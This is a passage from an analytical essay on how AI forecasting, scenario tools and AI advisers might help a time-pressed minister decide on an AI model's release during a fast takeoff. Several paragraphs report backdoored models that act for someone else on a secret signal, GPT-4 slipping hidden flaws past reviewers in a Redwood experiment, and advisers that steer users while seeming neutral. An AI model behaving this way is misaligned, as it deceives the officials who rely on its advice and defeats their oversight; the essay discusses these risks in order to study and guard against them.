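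Combining models does not always work, though. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the median of 12 models matched 925 human forecasters, but on only 31 questions. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the mean and the median of four models did no better than the best of the four, and the market price beat them all. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested AI models and people on the prospects of new ventures, which is closer to the questions a company board faces. Combining evaluators rarely beat the best single one and often did worse when weaker ones were included.

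Using more computation on each forecast also has limits. Cao and colleagues found that their ordinary agent did markedly worse when they limited the model to brief reasoning, so some reasoning helps. But three "deep research" agents, which browse dozens of pages and write long reports, cost more per question than the layered system and were less accurate, although two of the three ran on older models. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning beyond a moderate level brings much smaller gains on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and sometimes reduces accuracy. Search within long documents is the exception that matters most for condensing. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), accuracy at finding a passage in a long text kept improving as the model was allowed more reasoning. A system that has to find the one important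 paragraph in a thousand reports may therefore need much more computation than one that answers a forecasting question.

For a single question, then, most of the gain seems to come from the first five or ten forecasts, which would cost a few tens of dollars at FutureSearch's prices. A good part of the attention claim is therefore right, since more computation on the same question soon adds little. But this is because the forecasts share errors, not because the minister is short of time.

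There is more room to use computing power when the analysis covers more questions. Yuan and colleagues could not reconcile large numbers of related forecasts because of the cost and the running time, so computing power was the limit in that case. Forecasting each of the minister's four options under all 1,024 combinations of circumstances would cost under $6,000 at the $1.40 a question that the leading tournament bots spent in 2025, and the result could still fit on one page. But these are conditional forecasts, which AI systems have done worse at, and $6,000 is far less than the billions that Cotra thought a funder might need to spend.

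### Forethought's designs

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools that its researchers think near-term AI could support. The first would let people ask about the future as they would with a search engine, for example how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns this into several precise questions, forecasts each, and explains how the answers might differ from what the person had in mind. This explanation addresses a common weakness of forecasts for decision-makers, which is that a precise question may not be the one they meant.

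The second tool does scenario planning, which now takes workshops and many hours of experts' time. The user describes a situation and a proposed action. The system picks out the main people, organisations and forces involved, then simulates what happens next, with AI models choosing each party's actions and another model judging the consequences. It runs the simulation hundreds of times and looks for patterns. The user gets the likelihoods of the main outcomes, the points at which events could go either way, and a map of how the runs branch. The user can also ask what would happen under a different plan. The minister might learn that nearly all the runs in which hospitals suffer include one event, such as a thief copying the model from a customer's servers. She could see that on a diagram in seconds, then ask which of her four options makes the theft less likely.

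The third tool would analyze current events. A reader could click on any reported statement or action and get about a page of bullet points on the likely motives behind it, based mostly on public information. The minister could use it on the company's denial.

Forethought thinks a basic version of the first two is already achievable. It warns that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that a bias in the game master would affect every run, so hundreds of runs would produce a clear, convincing and wrong diagram. People might also trust the tools too much. Forethought expects the main users at first to be governments, companies and other organisations, where somebody would have to stake their reputation on introducing a tool. It also worries that if the tools reward ever larger spending on inference, those who can afford the most will outmanoeuvre everyone else. The forecasting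 results make that less likely for single questions, where rich and poor buyers would reach the plateau at nearly the same price, but nobody has shown where the plateau lies for scenarios.

### What no summary can settle

Suppose the tools produce a page with no errors. It gives a 2.4 per cent chance of an attack, below the 4 per cent at which blocking the release would be worthwhile, so the minister should allow the release. But the 4 per cent comes from valuing the damage at $1 billion. If she thinks patients' deaths should count for more and values the damage at $4 billion, the threshold drops to 1 per cent and she should block the release, even though the forecast is the same. An AI system can show her that the answer depends on this figure and help her think about it, but the judgement is hers, and she may not know what she thinks until she has read about the hospitals in some detail.

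Whoever decides what to withhold also needs a view of what matters. Deutsch raised a related objection to Simon, whom he thought too eager to throw out knowledge in the name of simplicity. By Caulfield's account, Deutsch argued that people interpret the abstractions of social science against their knowledge of history, and that the abstractions may lose their meaning without it. The minister will likewise learn little from a page that compares the risk to an earlier attack on hospitals if she does not know what happened then. If she reads only that page, it also becomes the kind of bottleneck Deutsch wanted to avoid. He wanted organisations to tolerate some repetition and let information travel by several routes, so that no single bottleneck could eliminate something important.

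She also has to convince other people. The figure of 2.4 per cent may satisfy her because she has questioned the assistant about it, but the company, her colleagues and the ally have not, and they will want different reasons. The company's managers care how she judged their monitoring, and the ally may care mostly about the precedent. AI can write a page for each of them, but each page takes time to read, and the objections come back to her. Forethought hopes that if many people can consult similar analyses, manipulating any of them will become harder. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that when many people privately consult one authoritative AI source, their errors become alike and their collective judgement gets worse. The minister and the ally might agree only because they had asked the same system.

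If she blocks the release and the company sues, its lawyers will question each of her reasons, including the doubling for the weakness in hospital software and the evidence behind it. The page will not be enough to answer them, so somebody in the ministry will need to have read the rest.

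## The reply that decisions can be delegated to trusted intermediaries

The minister need not be the person in the ministry who has read the rest, and usually isn't. Leaders have always governed through staff, agencies and experts. A prime minister approves a vaccine without reading the trial data, and a general moves troops on the word of officers who have studied the ground. On this view, the limit on what analysis could do for the minister's decisions was always the number of intermediaries she could trust to read and judge it for her, not her own six hours.

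Trustworthy people take years to train, and each has to earn trust separately. AI may ease the shortage of such people, because a developer can copy a system at almost no cost. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) adds that if developers learned to train systems that reliably seek the truth, leaders would worry less about being deceived by AI than by people. If the minister has good reason to trust one copy, she has much the same reason to trust a thousand more. Those copies could read the 60,000 pages that no official will open and advise her what to do. More computing power would then keep improving her decisions after she ran out of time to read.

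### Who decides when the minister signs

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The minister has formal authority over the AI model's release. If an official has studied the case for a month and she has no basis for disagreeing with him, she will sign what he proposes, so he has the real authority.

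Aghion and Tirole examine several sources of subordinates' real authority, including overload and urgency. A fast takeoff would bring plenty of both, so ministers would delegate more whether or not they meant to. In the theory, an official who expects the minister to act on his findings has more reason to investigate, but the minister loses some control over what happens.

Delegation can also be selective. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled an organisation whose front-line workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass on whatever they cannot solve. Suppose the ministry has three layers of officials below the minister, and each settles nine in ten of the cases it receives. Out of a thousand cases, one reaches her. If the takeoff brings ten thousand cases, ten reach her. To keep the number at one, each layer would have to learn to settle slightly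 more than 95 in a hundred. AI could plausibly help officials do that, at least with cases like those they have seen before.

But somebody has to recognise a hard case, and an unprecedented one may look routine. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026), a conceptual paper prompted by a commercial model for quick automated decisions, considers software that acts alone when it is confident and refers other cases to a person. The confidence threshold then determines who decides in practice, although nobody has changed the organisation chart. If the ministry's software refers only cases in which it is less than 90 per cent confident, it will not send the minister any case that it gets wrong with 90 per cent confidence or more.

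### Staff, public bodies and AI advisers

The smallest change would be to give the minister's existing staff better AI tools. Twenty officials working forty hours each on the release would have 800 hours, more than 130 times what she has, and could read 24,000 pages at a company director's pace. They know what she cares about, and she can question or dismiss them. But an official who has no time to check an AI system's conclusions will approve them, much as the minister approves the official's own, and real authority then passes to the system.

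A public body could do the reading for the whole government. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden suggested a non-partisan agency that would use the most advanced AI to advise on policy. His model was the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States Congress created in the 1970s to rely less on the president's budget office. His impression is that the Congressional Budget Office has been fairly successful. An AI agency would reduce the government's reliance on AI companies' own advisers, which matters to a minister regulating such a company. It would also make it harder for the party in power to shape the advice. Alternatively, a smaller body could just verify that any AI the government uses is neutral and honest.

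Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of advanced AI, made a bolder case for AI systems advising leaders directly in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He described what trusted AI advisers would have changed at each stage of the COVID-19 pandemic, which he thought had done more than $10 trillion of damage. Local officials in China may have played down the first cases to protect their careers. An honest AI adviser would have given them cover by recommending that they report the outbreak. Another could have warned the national leadership how much a pandemic would hurt the party. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control kept others from testing for the virus while its own test was delayed. An adviser could have shown the president how the delay would affect his chances of re-election and told him to overrule the agency.

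Shulman also thought it would have been worth spending at least ten times as much on producing vaccines before trials had finished. Politicians feared the embarrassment of paying for a vaccine that failed. If the public had known that a trusted AI system recommended the spending, refusing would have looked worse. Even a president who wanted vaccines quickly could not understand all the technology, or hire enough experts he trusted to deal with every delay. The AI system could also have followed his orders through the bureaucracy and found where they were stuck.

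Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power, and that an opposition party might ask its own advisers how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman answered that many people would find this horrible, and that the tactic works only if voters blame the wrong party, which good AI advice would make less likely. He added that top leaders can change a lot without persuading their opponents, because they already control the government and want results.

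The example is easier in hindsight, since Shulman knew by 2024 which vaccines had worked. An adviser in early 2020 would have had to forecast the outcome of each possible policy, and AI systems are worse at such conditional forecasts. In reply to a similar doubt, Shulman said that the people who understood the technology best were more likely to expect fast vaccines. Politicians had trouble identifying those people, and an AI adviser might have helped with that even if its own forecasts were no better than theirs.

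### Earning trust in an AI adviser

Finnveden argued in *Project ideas* that how someone could come to trust such an adviser depends on their own abilities. An organisation with its own AI developers could repeat the main experiments behind a system, or even the whole training run. Someone who does not understand the technical basics, or is too busy to look into them, has to rely on a track record or on the word of people and institutions they already trust. The minister is in that position. Finnveden therefore wants government auditors, opposition parties and allied governments to become able to check AI systems themselves. In the later article he favours having checkers of different political affiliations examine the same system, or train their own systems and see whether the answers agree.

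Shulman expected AI systems trained by political opponents to converge. Scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived, and he thought this agreement persuades people who know little about geology. Similarly, if left-wing and right-wing computer scientists each trained a system to predict events accurately, and the systems gave the same answer, a politician with no time to follow the reasoning could still draw a conclusion from the agreement.

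Agreement between AI systems built by political opponents would be good evidence that neither side had slanted its system, but weaker evidence that the answer was right, because both systems might have learned the same mistakes from the internet. Hill reports a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading AI models, judging what follows from a piece of text, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

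Track records take time to build, and a fast takeoff may not allow it. Ozzie Gooen, who has spent years developing tools for decision analysis, guesses in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that even if transformative AI were five years away, AI strategic advisers would need perhaps three of those years to become capable and win institutions' trust. He expects the process to be gradual and useful throughout, as people learn which answers they can rely on. Another difficulty is that the largest events happen only once. Shulman pointed out that developers can test a system on what happens to a million separate workers, but there is only one world economy. An adviser's excellent record on small questions may therefore be little evidence that it can predict what the minister's restriction would cause.

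Some failures might never appear in the record. Shulman warned that a developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular signal and then act for somebody else. He compared this to Russia or China buying American software, which their security agencies can search for flaws but can't certify as free of them. A government behind in AI would have the most trouble, because the leading country might refuse to hand over the system for inspection. Shulman thought weaker AI systems could still get useful help from a stronger one they didn't trust, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. They could cross-examine the stronger system and demand evidence under strict rules. To test the rules, researchers would train a strong system to deceive and see if it succeeds. In an early experiment of this sort, researchers at Redwood Research had GPT-4 try to slip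 hidden flaws into computer code. Shulman said they made some progress but didn't catch everything.

People may also trust an adviser more easily before they know what it will recommend. Finnveden thought that once an AI system contradicts a party's views, that party has a reason to call it unreliable. Beforehand, each side expects accurate methods to support its views and might agree to give them weight. Parliament would find it easier to set up an AI agency before the minister's case arises than in the week when hospitals, investors and an ally are waiting for the answer.

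An adviser who wins this trust may need no formal powers. In the model in Gans's *AI as Strategist* (2025), control over other people's decisions becomes less valuable as the strategist becomes more credible, because people follow the advice anyway. Gans calls the paper a thought experiment, and it assumes that AI does best where data are plentiful. But it suggests that an AI system could acquire real authority even if a parliament refused to give it any right to decide.

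### When a biased adviser is worth following

An adviser who reads everything may still lean towards a preferred answer. Adding one to the model with two limits shows how much bias a busy minister should accept. The adviser absorbs the whole analysis, which leaves an error variance of 1/(1+c), but then reports a figure that is off by b, measured in standard deviations of the minister's original uncertainty. Her expected squared error if she follows the adviser is

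1/(1+c) + b².

If she reads the analysis herself and absorbs κ nats, it is

1/(1+c) + [c/(1+c)] × e^(−2κ).

The last term is the uncertainty that the analysis could have removed if she had had the attention for it. She does better to follow the adviser when

b² < [c/(1+c)] × e^(−2κ).

The table gives the largest bias at which following the adviser is still as good as reading.

| Precision of the analysis (c) | She absorbs nothing | 0.1 nats | 0.5 nats | 1 nat |
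|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Suppose the standard deviation of the minister's uncertainty about the damage from the release is $400 million. With time to absorb a full nat from analysis of precision 10, she should reject an adviser who shades the estimate by more than $140 million. With time for only a tenth of a nat, she should accept any distortion below about $345 million. The busier a rational minister is, the more distortion she will accept, which makes delegation both useful and dangerous. In the second case, an adviser working for the company could distort the figure by $300 million and still leave her better off than if she had read the papers herself.

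Delegation also makes extra computing power more useful. When precision rises from 10 to 100, a minister who absorbs a tenth of a nat gains very little, but one who follows a fully informed adviser reduces her uncertainty by another 8 per cent of its original level. More computing power does not reduce the bias. If b is 0.5, a quarter of the original variance remains even with perfect analysis.

The calculation takes b as fixed, but the minister would have to guess it, and rare, large biases count heavily because the error is squared. Suppose an adviser's bias is usually 0.2, but there is a one in ten chance that he is hiding a bias of 3, perhaps because of a secret instruction. The average of b² is then 0.94, above the limit of 0.74 for a minister who absorbs a tenth of a nat from analysis of precision 10, so she should do her own reading. She should delegate only if the chance of the hidden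 bias is below about 8 per cent, or below 1 per cent if she has time to absorb a full nat. Bias may also grow with the stakes. An adviser with no reason to distort a hundred minor cases could have a strong reason to distort the one that decides a company's future, and the minister would have had no warning.

On the other hand, a bias she knows about does little harm. If her security agency always overstates threats by the same amount, she can subtract that amount. She can also consult advisers with opposite interests. If the company's analyst understates the damage by 0.5 and the agency overstates it by 0.4, their average is off by only 0.05. Reading two figures takes hardly longer than reading one, and she can spend some of her own time on questions where the figures differ widely. But consulting both advisers doesn't remove a bias that they took from the same AI system.

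If ten decisions arrive at once, an hour spent learning how biased an adviser is can help with all ten, while an hour spent reading about one decision helps only with that one. During an AI takeoff, a minister might therefore sensibly study her advisers instead of the issues, though whether people judge AI advisers well is a separate question.

### Voters, parties and the press

Voters already delegate. Most learn about policy from newspapers, parties and a few experts, and have little reason to check what they are told. When the analysis has precision 10, a voter who would otherwise absorb nothing should in principle accept a bias of up to 0.95, so even a fairly partisan newspaper is better than no source.

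But the voter has no good way to measure b, and may not want to. Shulman observed that hardly anybody would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them, yet given the choice, people prefer news that confirms their views. AI could produce much better propaganda for positions that few experts will defend today. Finnveden worried that people would ask their AI assistants to shield them from opinions they find reprehensible, some of which may be correct, and that communities would press their members to do so.

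Shulman still thought the most likely result was a large improvement in what people believe. An independent group could use AI to check a billion claims, far more than any newspaper's staff could manage, and voters would need only the verdicts. He thought the political effect could be enormous if even 5 per cent of voters switched sides because of reliable assessments of the parties. He also saw some use in systems identified with one side, such as Grok, which Elon Musk's company presents as an honest alternative to other chatbots. If Grok gives conservatives an accurate but unwelcome answer, they may believe it because they don't suspect it of working for their opponents. However, a watchdog's verdicts save attention only if the public already trusts the watchdog, and more computation cannot create that trust.

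### Tools that win trust without deserving it

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that the shortage will move in this direction. As AI takes over research and software development, anyone with enough money for compute will be able to build strong tools for working out what is true. The difficulty will be getting people to trust the right tools and keeping those tools accurate on questions where accuracy is hard to check.

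One of its two main worries is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use, so an early but mediocre one can become hard to displace. Commercial incentives may make this worse if the tool promotes itself and disparages its rivals. Someone with a political agenda could also deliberately build an adviser that only appears neutral. The ministry might have chosen its assistant in a quiet year because it was slightly better than the competition. Once decisions arrive ten times as fast, nobody would have a free month to compare it with newer ones.

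The other worry is epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without their noticing. This can happen when developers have only readers' approval to train on, as with policy papers, and the tool learns to persuade. Forethought thinks the risk is fairly low for forecasting, because forecasts can be checked against events, and highest for conceptual research, because people are poor at judging whether an idea has clarified something or only feels satisfying. Its most extreme example is humanity handing the future to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, or mistreating digital minds that are conscious. Using other AI systems as judges may not help, because their small errors could compound.

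Forethought recommends guarding against lock-in with open tools that outsiders can audit, so that people can settle disputes over which one to trust by inspecting them. It would like the developers to be organisations whose incentives match the public's, but admits that these rarely have the most money. As a compromise, poorer organisations with better incentives could publish evaluations of the tools that richer ones build. Forethought also argues that people who worry about lock-in shouldn't necessarily wait, since some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway. For misalignment, it suggests studying how current tools fail and collecting records of wise human decisions, which takes human time and so should start now, but it says it has no clear picture of the solution.

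Finnveden's article describes evaluations that come closer to measuring b. Evaluators could check whether an AI system contradicts itself with different audiences, or becomes evasive about subjects in which its developer has a commercial interest. They could also test people on a topic after they talk with the system about related matters. If those people do worse than others, the system may be misleading them even if everything it said was true. Such tests would probably catch an ordinary commercial slant, but not a model trained to change its behaviour only in response to a secret signal.

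### Who answers for the decision

Suppose the minister blocks the release on an AI adviser's recommendation, the advice turns out to be wrong, and the company loses $40 million. Parliament and the company's lawyers will want her to explain her decision, and she may be able to say only that the adviser had been right before. Hill argues that holding a person formally accountable gives little assurance if that person had no access to the important grounds for the decision or no effective way to intervene. The paper also cites work by Elish on complex automated systems in which human operators are blamed for outcomes they had very little control over.

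Ministers already answer for agencies whose work they don't understand in detail. They are responsible for who runs the agency, what it may decide alone and when it must come back to them. A minister could answer for an AI adviser in the same way, by defending her choice of system, the evaluations she relied on and the threshold for referring cases to her. She can meet this narrower responsibility only if independent evaluations exist. A non-partisan agency would help, because parliament could summon its head.

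Shulman counted it in favour of AI advisers that officials could use them to deflect blame. This helps when the adviser is right and officials are timid. When the adviser is wrong, everyone involved can say they followed the recommendation, so none of them has much reason to question it. A ministry can dismiss an official who misled the minister and keep the rest of the staff. But if thousands of copies of one AI system share a fault, the ministry has to replace or distrust all of them at once, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

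Gooen thinks that fears of losing control by delegating to AI are often semantic. Few people worry about the electrical engineering inside their computers, and what matters is whether leaving it to engineers has served them well. But people notice when a computer doesn't work, while the minister may never learn what would have happened if she had allowed the release. Gans suggests extending an AI strategist's authority in stages as it proves effective, which would limit the damage from an early mistake. But when nobody can observe the results of a decision, there may be no proof on which to base the next stage.

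## The reply that only a few decisions matter

Some people accept that nobody can read all the analysis but think this hardly matters, because a handful of choices will mostly determine how a fast takeoff turns out. On this view, the minister could leave most of her decisions to an adviser she does not fully trust, provided that mistakes in them would do little harm. She might then have time to make the rest herself.

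The model with two limits shows how strong this reply can be. When ten decisions arrived at once, the minister had one nat of attention for all of them. With analysis of precision 10 and equal stakes across the decisions, she avoided 16.5 per cent of the avoidable harm by dividing her attention evenly. If one decision instead accounts for 70 per cent of the avoidable harm, and she gives it the whole nat and guesses at the other nine, she avoids 55 per cent, more than three times as much.

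Concentrating her attention also makes computing power more useful. Raising the precision from 10 to 1,000 avoids another 5.4% of the total harm if she concentrates, but only 1.6% if she spreads her attention over all ten. If the total harm is $100 billion, the difference is nearly $4 billion.

Stakes could be this unequal because some decisions are much harder to reverse than others. If the minister lets a company sell access to a model on its own servers, she can withdraw permission next month, but if she lets the company publish the model for anyone to copy, she can't recall the copies. Nobody has measured how unequal the stakes of a takeoff would be, though, and the 70 per cent is only an illustration.

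### What a forecast is worth

A high-stakes decision does not deserve much analysis if nothing the minister could learn would change it. The value of information is how much better she can expect a decision to turn out if she learns something before making it.

Suppose, as before, that blocking the release costs $40 million and prevents an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. The minister thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of that attack if she allows the release.

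| | An attack is coming (3%) | No attack is coming (97%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $1,000 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Block | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |

She allows it. If a perfect forecaster could tell her whether an attack was coming, she would block only in the 3 per cent of cases where the answer was yes. Her expected cost would fall from $30 million to 0.03 × $40 million, or $1.2 million, so the forecast is worth $28.8 million to her. No analysis of this question can be worth more, however much compute her staff use.

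Her agency's investigation of the second weakness in hospital software will be less reliable. If it raises the alarm in 90 per cent of cases where an attack is coming and 10 per cent where none is, an alarm would raise the probability of an attack to about 22 per cent, and she would block the release. Without an alarm, the probability would fall to about 0.3 per cent, and she would allow the release. Her expected cost with the investigation would be about $8 million, so it is worth about $22 million.

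A sloppier investigation might raise the alarm in 50 per cent of cases where an attack is coming and in 40 per cent of the others. Its alarm would raise the probability of an attack only from 3 to 3.7 per cent. That is still below the 4 per cent at which blocking becomes worthwhile, so she would allow the release whatever the investigators found and gain nothing from what she learned.

Even the perfect forecast can be worth nothing to her. Suppose a foreign developer has already published an equally capable model, so that criminals can attack whether or not she blocks this one. Blocking the release would then cost $40 million without preventing any of the $1 billion of damage from an attack. Allowing it is cheaper whether or not an attack is coming, so the forecast can't change her decision. It might still help the health minister decide whether to pay for better defences in hospitals.

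Information is worth most to someone who is nearly undecided. At a 4 per cent chance of an attack, the perfect forecast would be worth $38.4 million, but at 0.1 per cent it would be worth less than $1 million. There is some evidence that people allocate their attention this way. Matějka's *Introduction to Rational Inattention* (2018) describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues emailed employers and landlords a link to an applicant's details and recorded who clicked on it. Employers, who invited about one applicant in ten, gave less attention to applicants with Vietnamese or Roma names, while landlords, who invited about 80 per cent, gave them more. Employers were looking for a few people to accept and landlords for a few to turn away, so each group read more about the applicants whose details it thought might change its decision.

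The experiment also shows a danger in the rule. An employer who expects little of a group doesn't open the CVs that might correct that belief. In the same way, a minister who reads only what seems likely to change her mind may overlook the decisions she has misjudged most.

### Dividing attention between two questions

Suppose two decisions are important enough for the minister's own attention, the release and a treaty with the ally. Each depends on a quantity she doesn't know. Her uncertainty about the first has variance σ₁² and about the second σ₂², and she has κ nats to divide between them. The error that remains is

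σ₁² × e^(−2κ₁) + σ₂² × e^(−2κ₂), with κ₁ + κ₂ = κ.

Matějka gives the division that makes this as small as possible:

κ₁ = κ/2 + ¼ ln(σ₁²/σ₂²).

If she has one nat, and the variances are 4 for the release and 1 for the treaty, she should give the release 0.85 nats and the treaty 0.15. The remaining error is 1.47, compared with 1.84 if she divides her attention equally. The formula gives more attention to the more uncertain question, so that both are left with the same error, 0.74 each. If a mistake about the release would do more harm than one about the treaty, she can first multiply the release's variance by the ratio of the harms.

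The formula holds only while the ratio of the variances is below e^(2κ), which is about 7.4 for one nat. Above that, the treaty gets no attention, because even the last moment spent on the release removes more error than the first moment spent on the treaty would. The cutoff falls as she gets busier, and with a tenth of a nat to divide it is about 1.2. So under the theory, the best policy in a fast takeoff is close to the reply's proposal to choose the most important question and ignore the others.

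But the minister only guesses at the variances. Suppose she puts them at 8 for the release and 1 for the treaty, and so ignores the treaty. If she is right, the remaining error is 2.1, compared with 3.3 for an equal split. If the treaty's variance is really 20, the remaining error is 21.1, compared with 10.3 for an equal split. Ignoring the treaty therefore reduces the error by 1.2 if she is right and increases it by 10.8 if she is wrong, so an equal split is better if the chance of such a mistake is above about 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, the formula applied to her average estimate of the treaty's variance gives the treaty about a quarter of her attention.

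Guesses of this kind usually rest on what has varied in the past. Matějka reports that, in American price data, firms change their prices quickly when conditions in their own industry change and slowly when the whole economy changes. On his account, managers watch their own business because it usually varies more. A minister with the same habit would watch her budget and her party, and could be slow to notice a larger change.

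### Questions that can wait

Timing can also shorten the list. Researchers at Forethought have proposed that people who work on AI strategy should focus on questions that somebody must answer before AI multiplies the capacity for such work, and postpone the rest. For concreteness, they define this early period as ending a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's. They guess this is about five years away, with a range of roughly one and a half to fifteen. Research added now to a question that can wait may be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, because far more research will be done before anyone has to act on the answer.

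Their rule would postpone work on how to divide galaxies, on legal regimes for living with superintelligent agents, and on the exact terms of deals with AI systems. It would keep current work on what AI will do to institutions in the next few years, which early choices would be hard to undo, and which uses of AI people should speed up. They would also keep some conceptual work, because AI may become good at research within existing concepts before it can devise better ones. They still recommend a quick first answer to the postponed questions, partly in case they are wrong about what can wait.

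The philosopher Toby Ord objected that help from AI may not come in time. The takeoff might happen inside a company that doesn't do this kind of work, or AI might improve more slowly at the necessary kind of thinking than at other kinds. The answer might be needed earlier than anyone expected. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question as people can do now, and a 50 per cent chance that it will add nothing appreciable, work on the question today keeps about half its value. The best project on one subject is often more than twice as good as the best on another, so halving the value often shouldn't change what a researcher does. On a common assumption about diminishing returns, people should do half as much work on such a question as on an equally important one that cannot wait. With a 90 per cent chance of help, they should do a tenth as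 much. Ord thought that for many questions it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident of help, so he would use timing as one consideration in choosing questions and not as a filter.

The Forethought side accepted the arithmetic but doubted that it was the right way to frame the problem. They argued that work done now on a question that can wait matters mainly if the help never arrives, so researchers should ask how much they could achieve in that case. Researchers might achieve more or less then, and might do better still by making the help more likely to arrive. The Forethought side also thought that confidence above 90 per cent was sometimes reasonable. For example, people before the industrial revolution could safely have predicted that capacity for thinking about space strategy would grow greatly before anyone went to the moon. Ord agreed that conditioning on the absence of help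 was technically correct, and that changing whether the help comes could be important.

Both sides were discussing how to use researchers' time. The minister has another reason to be cautious about postponing a question, which is that she would have to read the analysis when she has the least time, even though compute would be plentiful by then. The researchers expect human attention to strategy to expand as well, but they warn against assuming that everyone will quickly defer to AI advice. She can safely postpone a question if she lacks only the analysis. But if the answer will be hard for her colleagues or the ally to accept, somebody has to start explaining the question well before the decision is due.

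Some questions may call for human judgement however good AI becomes. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, a forum post, raises the problem of which questions people can safely defer to AI and which they need to reason through themselves. Its author worries about people deferring too much and about them deferring too little.

### Recognising the decision in time

Concentrating on the decisions that matter requires recognising them while there is still time to act. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the classic study of how governments fail at this, examines why Japan's attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. American intelligence could read Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. Wohlstetter concluded that the government had plenty of relevant material but too much irrelevant material around it. The CIA's *Book review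 of Pearl Harbor* quotes her observation that analysts can pick out the signals that mattered far more easily once they know what happened. Before the attack, signals about Pearl Harbor had several possible meanings and competed for attention with a vast number from the war in Europe.

Some of the trouble was a shortage of attention that AI could relieve. No person or agency had all the signals at any one moment. Only a few key people saw the decoded Japanese messages, too briefly to examine them critically, and each assumed that the others would interpret them the same way. An AI system with access to all the material could have compared every message with the others and pointed out where two readers disagreed. But rivalry between the services and strict secrecy kept the material apart, and a government that withholds a message from its officials may also withhold it from a shared AI system.

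Other causes of the surprise at Pearl Harbor had less to do with the volume of signals. People noticed signals that fitted what they already expected. No attack had followed the alerts in June, July and October of 1941. The Japanese used deception and made their final decision to attack only at the last minute, so there was less to discover than it seems in hindsight. The last estimates before the attack did not include Pearl Harbor among the likely targets. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, an article for intelligence officers, emphasizes national stereotypes and wishful thinking. If he is right, a reader with unlimited time could have made the same mistake, and an AI system that had learned the same stereotypes might have made it faster.

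The CIA's reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, thought that the growth of American intelligence after the war had substantially eliminated many of these weaknesses, and that Wohlstetter's pessimism was no longer fully justified. But four decades after her book was published, the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 cited it to draw parallels with Pearl Harbor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. The intelligence system was by then much larger than in 1941, which casts doubt on Kirkpatrick's confidence, although two famous failures can't show how many attacks the larger system prevented.

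The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, described causes of surprise that more reading would not remove. In the passage quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he included contingencies that occur to nobody and those that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. He added that people cannot rise to an occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, "which is usually too late". Schelling saw less danger in reading signals unskilfully than in expecting too little and routinely obsessing over a few dangers. A minister who has decided that only three questions matter is at risk of the same obsession.

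Historians' judgements allow a broader test than single disasters do. *Predicting history* (2019), by Risi, Sharma and three colleagues, compares what American diplomats thought important at the time with what historians thought important decades later. It covers the 1.95 million cables that the State Department stored between 1973 and 1979, of which historians later chose 1,723, about 0.09 per cent, for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers scored each cable's apparent importance at the time partly from its secrecy and whether its author had marked it for high-level attention.

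The diplomats recognized some of what mattered. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian revolution. But across the whole collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to enter the official record. The best cutoff selected 770 cables, of which 17 entered the record. The researchers also trained a machine-learning model on the text and markings of cables from the earlier years. It selected 200 cables from 1979, of which 27 entered the record, and missed many others that historians later chose.

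At ten minutes a cable, a reader using the diplomats' markings would spend about seven and a half hours for each important cable found, compared with about an hour and a quarter using the model, so better sorting saves attention. The model was also much cruder than the language models of 2026, which can follow an argument rather than just count words.

The researchers set out to test an argument by the philosopher Arthur Danto that a better reader would not solve the problem. Danto imagined a chronicler who knew everything that had happened up to the present, and argued that even this chronicler could not know which events historians would consider important, because that depends on what happens next. The minister's task is a little easier, because she only has to know whether a decision is important enough for her six hours, not how it will look in fifty years. But if a decision matters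 because of what an opponent, a company or another government will do later, she faces a version of Danto's problem.

### Using computing power to find the decisions

These results suggest that AI systems could read everything that reaches the ministry and give the minister a short list of decisions that may deserve her attention. If a cable averages 500 tokens, reading all the cables would cost about $40 at four cents per million tokens, and about $39,000 at a thousand times that price.

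To rank the decisions, the systems would have to estimate what is at stake in each, how likely the relevant events are, and how far the forecast would have to move to change the choice. This is the value-of-information calculation, repeated for a thousand decisions. Rough estimates are good enough for most of them, since the systems can immediately drop any decision that no finding could change. The systems could also list contingencies for which no official is responsible, which would deal with Schelling's case in which everyone assumes somebody else is in charge.

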